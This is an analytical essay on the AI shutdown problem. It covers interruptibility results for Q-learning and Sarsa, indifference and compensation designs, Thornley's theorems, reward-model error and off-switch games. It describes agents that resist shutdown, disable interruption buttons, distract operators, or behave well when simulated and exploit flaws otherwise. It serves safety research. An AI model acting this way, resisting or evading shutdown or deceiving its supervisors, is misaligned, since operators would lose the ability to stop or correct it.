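Q-learning gives the same value to two corridors that differ only in how often operators stop the agent. This tie is structural, so it would still hold if the reward at the end were 7 or 700. According to Arbital, the algorithm may learn that standing still in the corridor brings little reward, but it does not learn that the corridor is a bad place to be.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under fairly strong assumptions. The world must have finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and rewards must be bounded. The agent must also keep trying every action in every state. Constant interruption could prevent this, so during learning each press of the button must have some chance of failing, though that chance may shrink toward zero over time.

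They also prove that Sarsa is not safely interruptible in general. In their example, an agent can get a reward of 0.9 per step by staying in one state, or 1 per step by also using a second state where operators can interrupt it. With a discount factor of 0.5, using both states has a value of 2 without interruptions. Once at least half of the interruptions take effect, that value is at most 1.75, while staying in the first state has a value of 1.8, so Sarsa learns to stay where nobody interrupts it. A small change to the update fixes this. After an interruption, it uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the operator imposed.

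Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that whether an algorithm responds to interruptions depends on its long-run objective. Methods that simply search for the behaviour with the highest total reward do respond. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, had explained the difference by noting that Q-learning is "off-policy", meaning that it can learn about one way of behaving while following another. Langlois and Everitt show that this explanation fails, because one version of Sarsa is on-policy and still ends up with the same values as Q-learning.

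In one experiment by Langlois and Everitt, an agent chose between doing a task in a simulation and doing it for real. In either setting it could complete the task properly or exploit a flaw for 1 extra point. If it chose the real task, a supervisor first simulated its behaviour, and if the simulated agent exploited the flaw, the supervisor aborted the real task, with a penalty of 3 points. The agent trained with Q-learning chose the real task and tried to exploit the flaw in both settings, so the supervisor kept stopping it. The agent trained with an evolutionary search method learned to behave properly in the simulation and exploit the flaw in the real task. Each algorithm produced the same behaviour in all 100 training runs. Langlois and Everitt consider the Q-learning agent arguably preferable, because its behaviour makes the fault in its rewards obvious.

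A drawback of Q-learning's insensitivity to interruption is that the agent also doesn't learn to avoid damage to its own motors, because the algorithm cannot distinguish that damage from an operator's override.

### Modelling errors that destroy a structural tie

A structural tie is immune to payoff errors only while the model behind it is accurate. In the corridor, the tie depends on how the training system records an interruption. If the system logs that the agent stood still, the low reward counts against standing still. If it logs the intended action, walking on, the low reward counts against walking on. Q-learning then values the corridor at 5, and disabling the button becomes worthwhile despite the penalty of 1. Langlois and Everitt point out that designers can use this effect deliberately when they want an agent to avoid a hazard. But an engineer who logs the wrong action could unintentionally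 give an agent an incentive to resist interruption.

The same thing happens if the interruption acts on the environment instead of the agent's actions. A person who carries the robot indoors changes where it is, whatever it tries to do. Leike and colleagues built a test environment in which the interrupted agent has to stay in its cell until the episode ends, and there the agent gets the most reward by disabling the interruption.

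The training method matters too. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search directly for good behaviour can easily be made safely interruptible. Leike and colleagues list policy gradient, which adjusts an agent's behaviour towards actions that bring more reward, as not safely interruptible as it stands. Developers commonly train language-model agents with methods of this family, so the theorem about Q-learning gives little assurance about those agents.

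According to Arbital, the results assume an agent that neither reasons about itself nor modifies itself. An agent that plans with a model of its own future could work out that the corridor brings 5 on average. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled interruptions may also need a completely different solution. For example, operators who stop a robot at 2 a.m. every night want it to put down what it is carrying beforehand.

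In a game tree, a tie is usually fragile because the designer has described an outcome too coarsely. Two ways of reaching "shut down" may use different amounts of electricity, and if the agent's utility can depend on electricity, they are different outcomes and their tie is numerical. Errors in belief can also break a tie. If an agent wrongly thinks that one of two equivalent acts has a 1% higher chance of an outcome worth 10 more than the alternative, it values that act 0.1 higher.

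### The small-improvement test

Suppose someone has no preference between a job in Lisbon and a job in Oslo. Adding €10 a year to the Lisbon salary may not make them prefer Lisbon, even though they would rather have the Lisbon job with the extra €10 than without it. In that case they have a preference gap between the two jobs, because if the jobs had been exactly equal in value, the extra €10 would have made them prefer Lisbon.

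This is the small-improvement test. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) calls such changes "sweetening" and "souring" an option, and uses the agent's response to them to distinguish indifference from a preference gap. The tester must also check that the agent prefers the sweetened option to the original, because the improvement may have been too small to register.

The improvement must also apply to only one of the options. Raising the value of an outcome that two options share improves both, so it cannot reveal a structural tie. Adding a bonus to one option breaks such a tie at once. The table shows how each case typically responds to a small change.

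| Source of the lack of preference | Small error in an outcome's utility | Small bonus for one option only |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical tie | Preference appears | Preference appears |
| Structural tie | No preference | Preference appears |
| Preference gap | No preference | No preference |

### Thornley's theorems

Thornley proves three theorems about when agents will interfere with a shutdown button. The first is the one that Thorstad disputes. The agent's three options, which are to leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, change only the probability of a press, not what follows from a press or from its absence. The theorem makes six assumptions:

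- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- The agent predicts what it would choose or receive at the next step, and uses the predictions to evaluate its present actions.
- It is indifferent between histories that differ only in whether it tried to manipulate the button.
- Moving probability between prospects it is indifferent between makes no difference to it.
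- Its preferences are transitive: if it ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
- It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a lower one.

Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will reliably try to cause it. The proof shows that the agent treats its three actions as mixtures of the same two prospects, one with the button pressed and one with it unpressed, and chooses the mixture with the most weight on the prospect it prefers. The theorem doesn't assume complete preferences. By the last assumption, an agent with no preference between the two prospects has no preference for changing their odds.

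The second theorem explains why such a lack of preference will be rare if preferences are complete. It keeps the assumptions of transitivity and independence from other options, and adds completeness. If an agent with complete preferences lacks a preference between X and Y, it is indifferent between them, so anything better than X is also better than Y, and anything worse than X is worse than Y. In the small-improvement test, slightly improving either option will therefore always make the agent prefer it.

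Thornley illustrates this with an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short life or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer in each. The agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs of a short life and a long life, because each short life can tie with only one long one. The maximum share of ties falls as the agent distinguishes more outcomes. Extending the calculation to 0 to 100 facts gives 10,201 pairs and at most 101 ties, or about 1%.

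Armstrong's compensation term avoids this result by giving up independence from other options. The value it assigns to shutdown depends on what the agent could otherwise have achieved, so the comparison between two prospects can change with the other options available. Thornley sees some promise in this but notes the failures that Soares and colleagues found.

The third theorem covers cases where tampering with the button uses time or energy. An agent might then leave the button alone to save them, but Thornley shows that patience undermines this protection. The theorem assumes completeness, transitivity and independence from other options. It also assumes that the agent is indifferent between histories with the same utility at each step and the same time of shutdown, and that it is patient, meaning that in the cases at issue it is willing to give up some utility now for a larger gain later.

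For example, take an agent that would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first. Suppose it doesn't care whether shutdown comes straight after the 50 facts or after one further step with no discoveries. By transitivity, it prefers discovering nothing at the first step and 101 facts at the second to discovering 50 facts and then shutting down. It would give up all 50 facts to prevent the earlier shutdown, and more patient agents would give up more.

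Even if such an agent is exactly indifferent between a given history that continues and one that ends in shutdown, the theorem implies that it would sacrifice something now to avoid shutdown if this brought a better continuation, and to cause shutdown if this avoided a worse one. Thornley concludes that designers who want to be sure an agent won't manipulate its button must make it violate at least one of the theorem's assumptions. None is the obvious one to violate, though Thornley has since worked on training agents to have preference gaps, which violate completeness.

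### A conflict with sensible betting

A proof posted on an online forum in 2023 shows a further drawback of indifference. It uses two conditions. The betting condition requires that, if two actions give an event the same probability, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility. The indifference condition requires that, if one action has a higher expected utility than another both when the event happens and when it doesn't, the agent prefers the first. An agent that meets the indifference condition won't sacrifice utility just to change the event's probability.

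Suppose Northland and Southland are at war, and an agent can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side to win. The courier is a skilled peacemaker, so whichever country he visits will probably surrender. A winning bet pays 1. The courier charges 0.1 to carry a bet against the country he is visiting.

| Courier goes to | Bet on | Chance that Northland wins | Utility if Northland wins | Utility if Southland wins | Expected utility |
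|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

By the betting condition, an agent that sends the courier to Northland should bet on Southland. But by the indifference condition, it should prefer to keep that bet and send him to Southland, which saves the fee whoever wins. Once the courier is going to Southland, the betting condition favours a bet on Northland, and the indifference condition then favours keeping that bet and sending him to Northland. The agent's preferences are therefore circular, and it has no best action. Similar cases exist for any utility function that gives different values to at least two outcomes.

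The agent designed by Soares and colleagues plans as though nobody will press the button, so it satisfies the indifference condition but does not bet sensibly. It will bet against a press at terrible odds, even when the bet has no effect on whether anyone presses.

An agent with preference gaps can instead prefer the better bet for each destination and have no preference between destinations. It then bets sensibly without circular preferences or a reason to influence the war. The proof is therefore a serious problem for designs that rank every pair of actions, but it doesn't rule out every kind of neutrality.

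### How a shutdown request changes the agent's choice

Thorstad revises Thornley's model to reflect the objection that a shutdown request gives the agent new information. In the revised model, a human can ask the agent to shut down before it decides what to do about the button. The theorem describes the agent's preferences without a request, but safety depends on what it prefers after receiving one.

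A request can change the agent's choice by changing its estimate of the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that continuing is normally worth 10, continuing into a disaster is worth −50, and shutting down is worth 4. If the agent puts the chance of disaster at p, continuing is worth 10 − 60p. An agent that raises p to 0.2 after a request values continuing at −2 and chooses to shut down. At p = 0.05, it values continuing at 7 and resists.

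Thornley's assumptions can all hold in this case. The first theorem implies that, after the request, an agent with p = 0.2 would even try to get the button pressed. Thorstad doesn't count this as a failure, because agents may reasonably encourage their own shutdown when continuing to operate would lead to catastrophe.

Thorstad also rejects the assumption that the agent is indifferent to tampering, arguing that an agent that respects requests would mind defying one. If the agent in the example counts defiance as a loss of 5, it also complies at p = 0.05, because continuing is then worth only 2.

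Thornley doubts that developers could rely on such an aversion. Training might teach an agent not to block someone's path to the button, yet leave it willing to build a decoy button or talk people out of pressing the real one. The aversion might also be too weak. If continuing is worth 100 instead of 10, a loss of 5 for defiance makes little difference. Thorstad replies that failing to do everything people want is very different from causing a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. He adds that Thornley's argument needs a separate reason to expect agents to be so unconcerned. They therefore disagree about how much weight trained agents give to requests. In the example without a penalty for defiance, the agent is indifferent only at p = 0.1. A request that raises p well above 0.1 gives the agent a clear preference for shutting down, which small errors won't reverse.

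## Calculating how much payoff error the design tolerates

The largest payoff error that leaves an agent's choice unchanged depends on what the agent would lose by choosing differently. For a shutdown button, designers can calculate this limit from the payoff the agent must give up to tamper with the button and how much tampering changes the chance of a press.

### Errors in the compensation term

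With a compensation term that is too large by e, the agent of Soares and colleagues maximises

E[U_N | no press; a] + e × P(press; a)

The agent will therefore give up as much as |e| × Δ of its normal utility to raise the chance of a press by Δ if e is positive, or to lower it by Δ if e is negative.

Suppose e is −0.5 and the agent can lower the chance of a press from 0.5 to 0.1. The change is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the agent. If tampering reduces U_N by 0.1, the agent gains 0.1 overall, so it tampers. If tampering reduces U_N by 0.3, the agent would lose 0.1 overall, so it leaves the button alone.

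An error is therefore harmless as long as |e| is smaller than the payoff the agent gives up by tampering, divided by Δ. In the example, the design tolerates errors of up to 0.75 if the agent gives up 0.3 by tampering, and up to 0.25 if it gives up 0.1. When an agent has several ways to tamper, the one with the lowest ratio of payoff given up to Δ sets the limit.

This calculation assumes the same error for every action. A learned compensation term may be too large for one action and too small for another, which lets the agent gain without changing the chance of a press. Suppose two actions both leave that chance at 0.5, but the term is 0.5 too high for the first and 0.5 too low for the second. The first action then looks 0.5 better relative to the second than it should. The agent would give up nearly 0.5 of U_N to take the first action, regardless of how that action affects the operators'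 control.

### A fixed shutdown payoff

Designers could also skip the compensation term and give shutdown a fixed utility, c. Soares and colleagues show in their Theorem 1 that the agent will pay to prevent a press if c is too low, and the proof contains an exact threshold. Let v be the normal utility the agent expects if it leaves the button alone and nobody presses it, and let p be the chance that nobody does. Tampering costs k and raises that chance by Δ. The two options are worth

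Leave the button alone: p × v + (1 − p) × c

Prevent a press: (p + Δ) × (v − k) + (1 − p − Δ) × c

Preventing a press is better if

c < v − k × (p + Δ) / Δ

With the invented values v = 10, k = 0.1, p = 0.5 and Δ = 0.4, the threshold is 10 − 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.4 = 9.775.

Theorem 2 covers the opposite case, in which c is so high that the agent pays to cause a press. Soares and colleagues say only that its proof is symmetric, but the same algebra gives the threshold. Causing a press is better if

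c > v + k × (p − Δ) / Δ

This comes to 10 + 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.4 = 10.025. The agent therefore leaves the button alone if the shutdown payoff is between 9.775 and 10.025.

The band extends much further below 10 than above it because the agent bears the cost of tampering only if nobody presses the button. An agent that tries to prevent a press has a 0.9 chance of bearing the cost, while one that tries to cause a press has only a 0.1 chance. If the agent could guarantee a press, it would never bear the cost, so a payoff of 10.000001 would make it seek shutdown even if tampering cost 5.

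A compensation term removes this asymmetry. Anything that lowers the agent's normal utility lowers its compensation by the same amount, so the agent loses that amount in both branches. With the same numbers, the design tolerates an error of 0.25 in either direction.

The table shows how the limits shrink as the agent gives up less payoff by tampering. The agent here can raise or lower the chance of a press by 0.4. The last column gives the chance that the error in the compensation term falls within its limit, assuming the error is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1.

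| Cost of tampering | Safe fixed payoffs | Largest safe error in the compensation term | Chance that the error is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.775 to 10.025 | 0.25 | 98.8% |
| 0.01 | 9.9775 to 10.0025 | 0.025 | 19.7% |
| 0.001 | 9.99775 to 10.00025 | 0.0025 | 2.0% |

### Is exact equality necessary?

*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) calls balancing an agent's indifference "near-impossible" and proposes giving the agent an absolute duty not to interfere with the button. The best reply is a footnote in which Soares and colleagues observe that near-equality may be enough when manipulation takes effort or resources. Designers then only need to make the payoffs close enough to equal, which they fail to do about once in 80 attempts in the first row of the table but 49 times out of 50 in the last. Whether Barrington's pessimism is justified therefore depends on how easily the agent can tamper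 with the button.

The reply also assumes that tampering leaves the agent worse off. In the example from *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, the agent has a 10% chance of having a faulty reward function. If avoiding the button leaves the agent slightly worse off, the human has a strategy with an expected payoff of 0.9. If it leaves the agent slightly better off, no human strategy has a positive expected payoff. The paper considers this second case just as realistic, since the agent might find another use for the button's parts, and calls the good outcome in the first case brittle.

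When tampering itself benefits the agent, the safe band may not include exact balance. Suppose preventing a press directly adds 0.05 to the agent's payoff, causing one directly subtracts 0.1, and either action changes the probability of a press by 0.4. The agent then prevents the press if the compensation term is exactly right, and leaves the button alone only if the term is too large by between 0.125 and 0.25.

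### Why the band narrows as agents become more capable

A more capable agent can usually tamper with more effect while giving up less payoff. It also finds more ways to tamper. The lowest ratio of payoff lost to effect sets the limit on error, so a new option can lower the limit but never raise it. For example, suppose an agent can only cut a cable, which loses it 0.1 in payoff and has an effect of 0.4. The design then tolerates an error of 0.25. If the agent discovers a message that distracts the operator, which loses it 0.0001 and has an effect of 0.2, the limit falls by a factor of 500, to 0.0005.

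The errors may also grow as the agent expects to achieve more. If designers can estimate U_N to within 1%, they may be wrong by 0.1 when the agent expects to achieve 10, and by 10 when it expects 1,000.

Planning further ahead has a similar effect. If designers overestimate the reward for continuing by 0.001 per step, the errors add up to 0.1 over an indefinitely long run with a discount factor of 0.99, and to 1 with a discount factor of 0.999. An agent that shuts down immediately collects none of those later rewards, so almost none of this error is offset by a matching error in the value of shutting down.

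These errors matter only when designers estimate the compensation term separately, and more capable systems may learn their utilities more accurately. But to keep the agent inside the band, accuracy would have to improve as fast as tampering gets easier. There is no obvious reason why it should, because accuracy depends largely on the training data, while the ease of tampering depends on the agent's abilities.

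Operators can widen the range of payoff error that the design tolerates by adding ordinary security, such as a locked room, a second button or a guard, which may make tampering harder or less effective. These measures help against the methods that operators foresee, but the easiest method may be one they haven't thought of.

### Margins and learned values

A similar limit applies to any choice based on learned values. Suppose no option's learned value is wrong by more than η. The safe option can look at most η worse than it is, and the best alternative at most η better, so errors can close a gap of at most 2η. If the safe option's margin over the best alternative is larger than 2η, the agent still chooses the safe option. For example, a margin of 1 withstands any errors below 0.5. A tie has a margin of zero, so even the smallest error can break it.

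*A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (Kolomeytsev, 2026) proves this rule for agents that learn a value for each state and choose actions using a predictive model. The proof also shows that if errors change the agent's choice, the new choice is at most 2η worse than the best one.

This second result is reassuring for ordinary tasks, because an agent that picks the wrong one of two nearly equal actions loses little. It is much less reassuring for shutdown, because it measures the loss by the agent's own values. An agent can lose only 0.001 of U_N by resisting shutdown, while the people who wanted to stop it may lose a great deal.

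Even by the agent's own measure, losses can build up over a series of choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) restates a bound that Singh and Yee proved in 1994. If every state's learned value is within ε of the best achievable value, an agent that always takes the action that looks best loses at most

2γε / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.99, the loss can be as large as 198 times the error. The survey calls the bound pessimistic, though it does at least rule out unlimited losses.

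Reinforcement-learning researchers call the difference in value between the best action and the second best the "action gap". Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues illustrate why this gap matters in *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015), using an agent that repeatedly decides whether to eat cake. Eating brings a reward of 1 but has a 50% chance of leading to a permanently bad state. They set the numbers so that abstaining is worth 0, and eating once and then abstaining for good is worth −ε. An error of about ε is then enough to make the agent eat cake at every opportunity, which is the worst policy.

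The remedy changes how the agent values an action that leaves it in the same state. The usual method assumes that the agent will switch to the best action next time, while the new one assumes that it will repeat the same action. Eating cake is then worth −ε / (1 − γ/2), so with a discount factor of 0.99 the gap nearly doubles. Abstaining is still the best action, and it now takes larger errors to hide this. But if ε is zero, the gap stays at zero, so this method cannot protect an exact tie.

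Bellemare and colleagues suggest that wider gaps between action values may be crucial for systems that act on a fine time scale, such as robots. An agent that chooses 100 times a second loses little by making one poor choice, because it can correct it a hundredth of a second later. Its action values are therefore close together, but the errors in them may be just as large. For the same reason, obeying a stop command now may have almost the same value as obeying one step later, so the agent may keep putting it off.

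Kolomeytsev also bounds how often errors can change an agent's choice when small gaps are rare. Part of the bound shrinks as the learned values become more accurate, but the rest, which is the share of situations in which the best actions tie exactly, does not. An indifference design creates such ties where an unintended choice could do the most harm.

### How often small changes in value alter a choice

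Experiments on game-playing agents show how easily learned preferences can change. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) studied two widely used types of agent as they learned to play 15 Atari video games. After each update to the network's weights, the agent's preferred action, meaning the one with the highest learned value, changed on average in about 9% of states for one type and about 6% for the other. The researchers also informally asked more than 50 specialists how many updates it would take to change the preferred action in 10% of states. The median answer was 1,000, while the true figure for a typical agent was about one.

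Most of these changes did not seem to improve the agents' play. Late in training, when performance had stopped rising, each update still changed the preferred action in about 5% of states. This happened even in Pong, where the agent's play was arguably already optimal. Over ten million updates, such an agent changes its preferred action about a million times in the average state.

Small action gaps seem to partly explain the churn. When Schaul and colleagues used a training method that widens the gaps, churn fell substantially. Most switches were between actions that were not equivalent, and adding redundant actions made little difference. Shutting down and carrying on are also different outcomes, and an indifference design gives them nearly equal values.

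*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) reports that updating a network on one batch of examples also changes its outputs for states outside the batch. The resulting changes in learned values and in the agent's behaviour then affect each other as training continues. Further training on tasks unrelated to shutdown could therefore upset a balance that designers had carefully established.

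This evidence comes from video-game agents that were still learning. Once an agent's weights stop changing, it no longer churns, but it keeps whichever preference the last update left it with.

### Errors in reward models

For language models, the closest evidence comes from reward models, which learn from human comparisons to score answers. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten of them on the same set of about 50,000 comparisons. To save computing power, all ten shared one language model and differed only in a final layer of 2,048 weights. Even so, their scores for the same answer varied considerably, with a median variance above 3.8 (a standard deviation of nearly 2) on each of four test sets.

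The usual training formula gives these numbers a meaning. For two answers to the same prompt, A and B, a reward model with scores r_A and r_B predicts that people will prefer A with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

A difference of 2 points corresponds to a probability of about 88%, so an error of 2 points can turn indifference between two options into a clear preference for one.

Part of the disagreement could have been harmless. If one reward model gave every answer 2 points more than another did, both would rank the answers identically. To check for this, Banerjee and colleagues measured the difference between each model's scores for a preferred answer and a rejected one. The ten models disagreed substantially about this difference too.

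Nobody has measured the error in the compensation term of a real indifferent agent, but we can estimate a rough scale from these figures. If the term were wrong by 2 points, an agent would give up to 0.8 points to change the chance of a press by 0.4. By the formula above, people would prefer the better of two answers 0.8 points apart about 69% of the time. The agent would therefore tamper with the button unless doing so made its work noticeably worse.

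The training formula also creates a more basic problem. It compares answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to the scores of all answers to one prompt doesn't change its predictions. The data therefore don't determine how scores for one prompt compare with scores for another. But a compensation term has to compare what happens after a press with what happens without one, and for a language model these are different prompts. If developers learned the term from ordinary comparisons of answers, whether it balanced the two cases would be largely a matter of chance. To learn it from human judgements, they would have to ask people to compare whole histories, some with a press and some without.

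Reward models also have trouble with equally good answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes a test called Ties, with 102 prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one, and if the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the correct answers. A model could therefore pass with unequal scores for correct answers, such as 4.9 for "green" and 4.0 for "red", as long as every wrong answer scored below 3.1. An agent that always chose the highest-scoring answer would still say "green" every time. Among the leading models in 2025, the best score on Ties was 90.6 out of 100, and the model with the highest overall score got 81.2.

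How well a reward model does on this test depends heavily on chance. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports training the same reward model five times with different random seeds, which determine things like its initial weights and the order of its data. The standard deviation of its Ties score was 0.072, compared with 0.011 for its average score across all six parts of the benchmark. When the researchers repeated the training with a single seed, the standard deviation on Ties fell to 0.008. Two developers who followed the same training procedure could therefore get reward models that differ considerably in how they score equally good answers.

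The same paper shows how exact ties disappear when scores are continuous. The researchers had a language model judge 60,829 pairs of answers. When it gave whole-number scores from 1 to 5 on several criteria, 14.7% of the pairs tied. When the researchers averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each, 0.0% tied. Letting the judge reason before scoring raised this to 11.3%, because it then usually put all its probability on a single number.

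According to *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), small changes in wording that preserve the meaning can reverse which of two answers the same reward model prefers.

Averaging several reward models reduces the part of the error that differs between them. If ten independent estimates each have a standard deviation of 2, their average has a standard deviation of about 0.6, which is a useful improvement if the safe option leads by several points. Averaging helps much less when the design depends on balancing the payoffs of two branches. If tampering lowers the payoff by 0.001 and changes the chance of a press by 0.4, the compensation term has to be accurate to within 0.0025. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.001 would take four million independent estimates, and any error they shared would remain.

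## Checking the design against mistaken moves

Even if designers got every utility exactly right, the people and machines around the agent would still make mistakes. Game theorists have a standard test for finding equilibria that depend on nobody ever making a mistake.

### Trembling-hand perfection

Suppose two managers must both sign a contract before a project can start. The project is worth 1 to each of them, and each cell shows what both receive.

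| | Other manager signs | Other manager doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Sign** | 1 | 0 |
| **Don't sign** | 0 | 0 |

It is a Nash equilibrium for both managers to sign. It is also a Nash equilibrium for neither to sign, because one signature achieves nothing and a manager who signs alone still gets 0. But signing weakly dominates not signing, which means that a manager who signs does at least as well whatever the other does, and better if the other also signs.

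The economist Reinhard Selten devised a test that removes the second equilibrium. Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*, treats mistakes as slips of a trembling hand. The test has three steps:

1. Require every player to make every possible move with at least some small probability.
2. Find the equilibria of this altered game.
3. Let the small probabilities shrink to zero, and see which equilibria of the original game the altered ones approach.

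An equilibrium that passes this check is called trembling-hand perfect. Suppose the other manager means not to sign but signs by mistake with probability ε. Signing is worth ε and not signing is worth 0, so signing is better however small ε is. The equilibrium in which neither manager signs therefore fails. If the other manager means to sign but forgets with probability ε, signing is worth 1 − ε and not signing is worth 0, so the equilibrium in which both managers sign passes.

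In two-player games like this one, an equilibrium passes this check exactly when neither player's strategy is weakly dominated. With three or more players, some equilibria fail even though no player uses a weakly dominated strategy.

Selten had already proposed a definition of perfection in 1965, to exclude equilibria that rely on irrational choices in parts of the game that play never reaches. That definition did not remove every such difficulty, and in 1975 he called his earlier use of the word "perfect" premature. Trembles help because they give every part of the game some chance of being reached.

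In a game tree, a tremble can affect either a whole plan or each separate move. The choice matters because players who expect to make mistakes later may prefer a plan that doesn't depend on their own later moves. Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, note that perfect equilibria never use weakly dominated strategies when trembles affect whole plans, but may use them when trembles affect separate moves. The two versions agree if each player moves only once.

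### Costly mistakes and every pattern of mistakes

An equilibrium passes Selten's test if it survives just one pattern of increasingly rare mistakes, and adding an irrelevant option can create such a pattern. For example, the added option might let each manager tear up the contract.

| | Other signs | Other waits | Other tears it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sign** | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| **Wait** | 0 | 0 | −1 |
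| **Tear it up** | −3 | −1 | −2 |

Tearing up the contract is always worse than waiting, so neither manager would choose it. But adding that option lets the equilibrium in which both wait survive mistaken moves. If the other manager plans to wait but mistakenly signs 1% of the time and tears up the contract 1% of the time, signing is worth 0.01 − 0.03 = −0.02 and waiting is worth −0.01, so waiting is better.

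In 1978 Roger Myerson proposed a stricter test, proper equilibrium, in which mistakes that lower a player's payoff more must be much rarer than those that lower it less. If one strategy has a lower payoff than another, a player may use it at most ε times as often. When both managers wait, signing by mistake barely lowers a manager's payoff, while tearing up the contract lowers it by about 1. Tearing it up must therefore be far rarer than signing, which makes signing the better choice again.

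Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens went further in 1986 by requiring robustness to every pattern of small mistakes. A single equilibrium often can't meet this standard, so they defined strategic stability for sets of equilibria. A set is stable if, for every pattern of small mistakes, the game with those mistakes has an equilibrium close to some member of the set, and no smaller set has this property.

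The right test for a shutdown system depends on what causes its mistakes. Myerson's condition requires worse mistakes to be less likely. That fits a careful operator, but not a faulty network, which drops a vital stop command as readily as a trivial one.

### A robot that is certain it is right

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that wants to maximise a human's utility but may not know what that utility is. The robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or "defer", which means proposing the action and waiting for the human to allow it or press the off-switch. The action is worth u to both the robot and the human.

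| | Human would allow it | Human would press the switch |
|---|---|---|
| **Act without asking** | u | u |
| **Defer** | u | 0 |
| **Switch itself off** | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the robot is certain that u is 10. A perfectly rational human would allow the action, so acting and deferring are both worth 10 and the robot is indifferent. If the human presses the switch by mistake with probability ε, deferring is worth (1 − ε)u, which is εu less than acting. At an error rate of 1%, the robot loses 0.1 by deferring.

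Acting weakly dominates deferring, so deferring is not trembling-hand perfect. In the only trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, the robot acts without asking, although the human would have allowed the action. Properness and stability select the same equilibrium, because the only mistake the human can make is to block the action, which always makes deferring worse than acting.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a matching result, that a robot certain of the action's value finds deferring optimal only if the human is perfectly rational. If the robot is certain that the action is harmful, it switches itself off, which does not threaten human control. Ignoring the human is sometimes right. In their example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off-switch. The danger is that a robot can be just as certain when its values are mistaken.

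### Mistaken moves and mistaken payoffs

A tie that doesn't depend on the exact payoffs can still break when a player makes a mistaken move. The certain robot's tie survives an error in u. If the robot thinks the action is worth 9 instead of 10, acting and deferring are both worth 9, because both end with the same action. A human mistake breaks the tie because it changes the probability that deferring leads to that action.

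A compensation term that designers estimate separately has the opposite weakness. Suppose an agent can obstruct its shutdown button without affecting its normal utility, so it is indifferent between obstructing the button and leaving it alone. Accidental presses by an operator do not break this indifference if they are unrelated to how the work is going, but an error in the term does.

| Tie | Small payoff error | Small chance of a mistaken press |
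|---|---|---|
| Certain robot: act or defer | Tie survives if the error affects both equally | Robot acts |
| Compensated agent: obstruct the button or leave it alone | Tie breaks if the error affects only the compensation term | Tie survives |

Surviving trembles gives no reason to expect the compensated agent to leave the button alone, because obstructing it also remains a best reply. The designers must also allow for mistakes when they calculate the compensating term. Suppose they assume that every shutdown goes smoothly, but one in a hundred goes wrong and is worth 20 less by the shutdown utility. The term is then too small by 0.2, and the agent gains by preventing a press. With the earlier numbers, the agent still leaves the button alone if tampering loses it 0.1, but not if tampering loses it only 0.01.

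Payoff errors can also break the certain robot's tie if they affect only one option. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) shows that if asking the human lowers the robot's payoff at all, a certain robot never defers, even to a perfectly rational human. A small bonus for deferring would have the opposite effect. Payoff errors can therefore push this robot towards deferring or towards acting, while human mistakes always push it towards acting.

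The general result on small payoff errors doesn't guarantee that the certain robot will still defer. According to van Damme's *Strategic Equilibrium* (2002), Kohlberg and Mertens proved that every game has at least one connected group of equilibria such that, after any slight change in payoffs, there is still an equilibrium near the group. In the certain robot's game, all the equilibria form one such group, including those where the robot acts and those where it defers, so the equilibrium that remains may be one where the robot acts.

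Trembles matter less in games without exact ties. In *On the Equivalence Between (Quasi-)Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium*, Pimienta and Shen complete a proof that perfect equilibrium coincides with sequential equilibrium in generic game trees. Sequential equilibrium is a weaker concept that requires each choice to be best given what the player believes at that point, but not to survive mistakes. The certain robot's deference meets this weaker standard but fails the trembling-hand test, which is possible only because the robot's payoffs tie exactly.

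### A margin created by uncertainty

Now suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +1 with probability 0.7 and −1 with probability 0.3 (an illustrative calculation). Acting is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A perfectly rational human allows the action only if it is good, so deferring is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability ε, deferring is worth

0.7 × (1 − ε) − 0.3 × ε = 0.7 − ε

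The robot therefore defers until the error rate reaches 30%. Its uncertainty gives deferring a margin of 0.3, because the human can stop the action when it would do harm. With this margin, the robot still defers if it misjudges the value of each option by less than 0.15.

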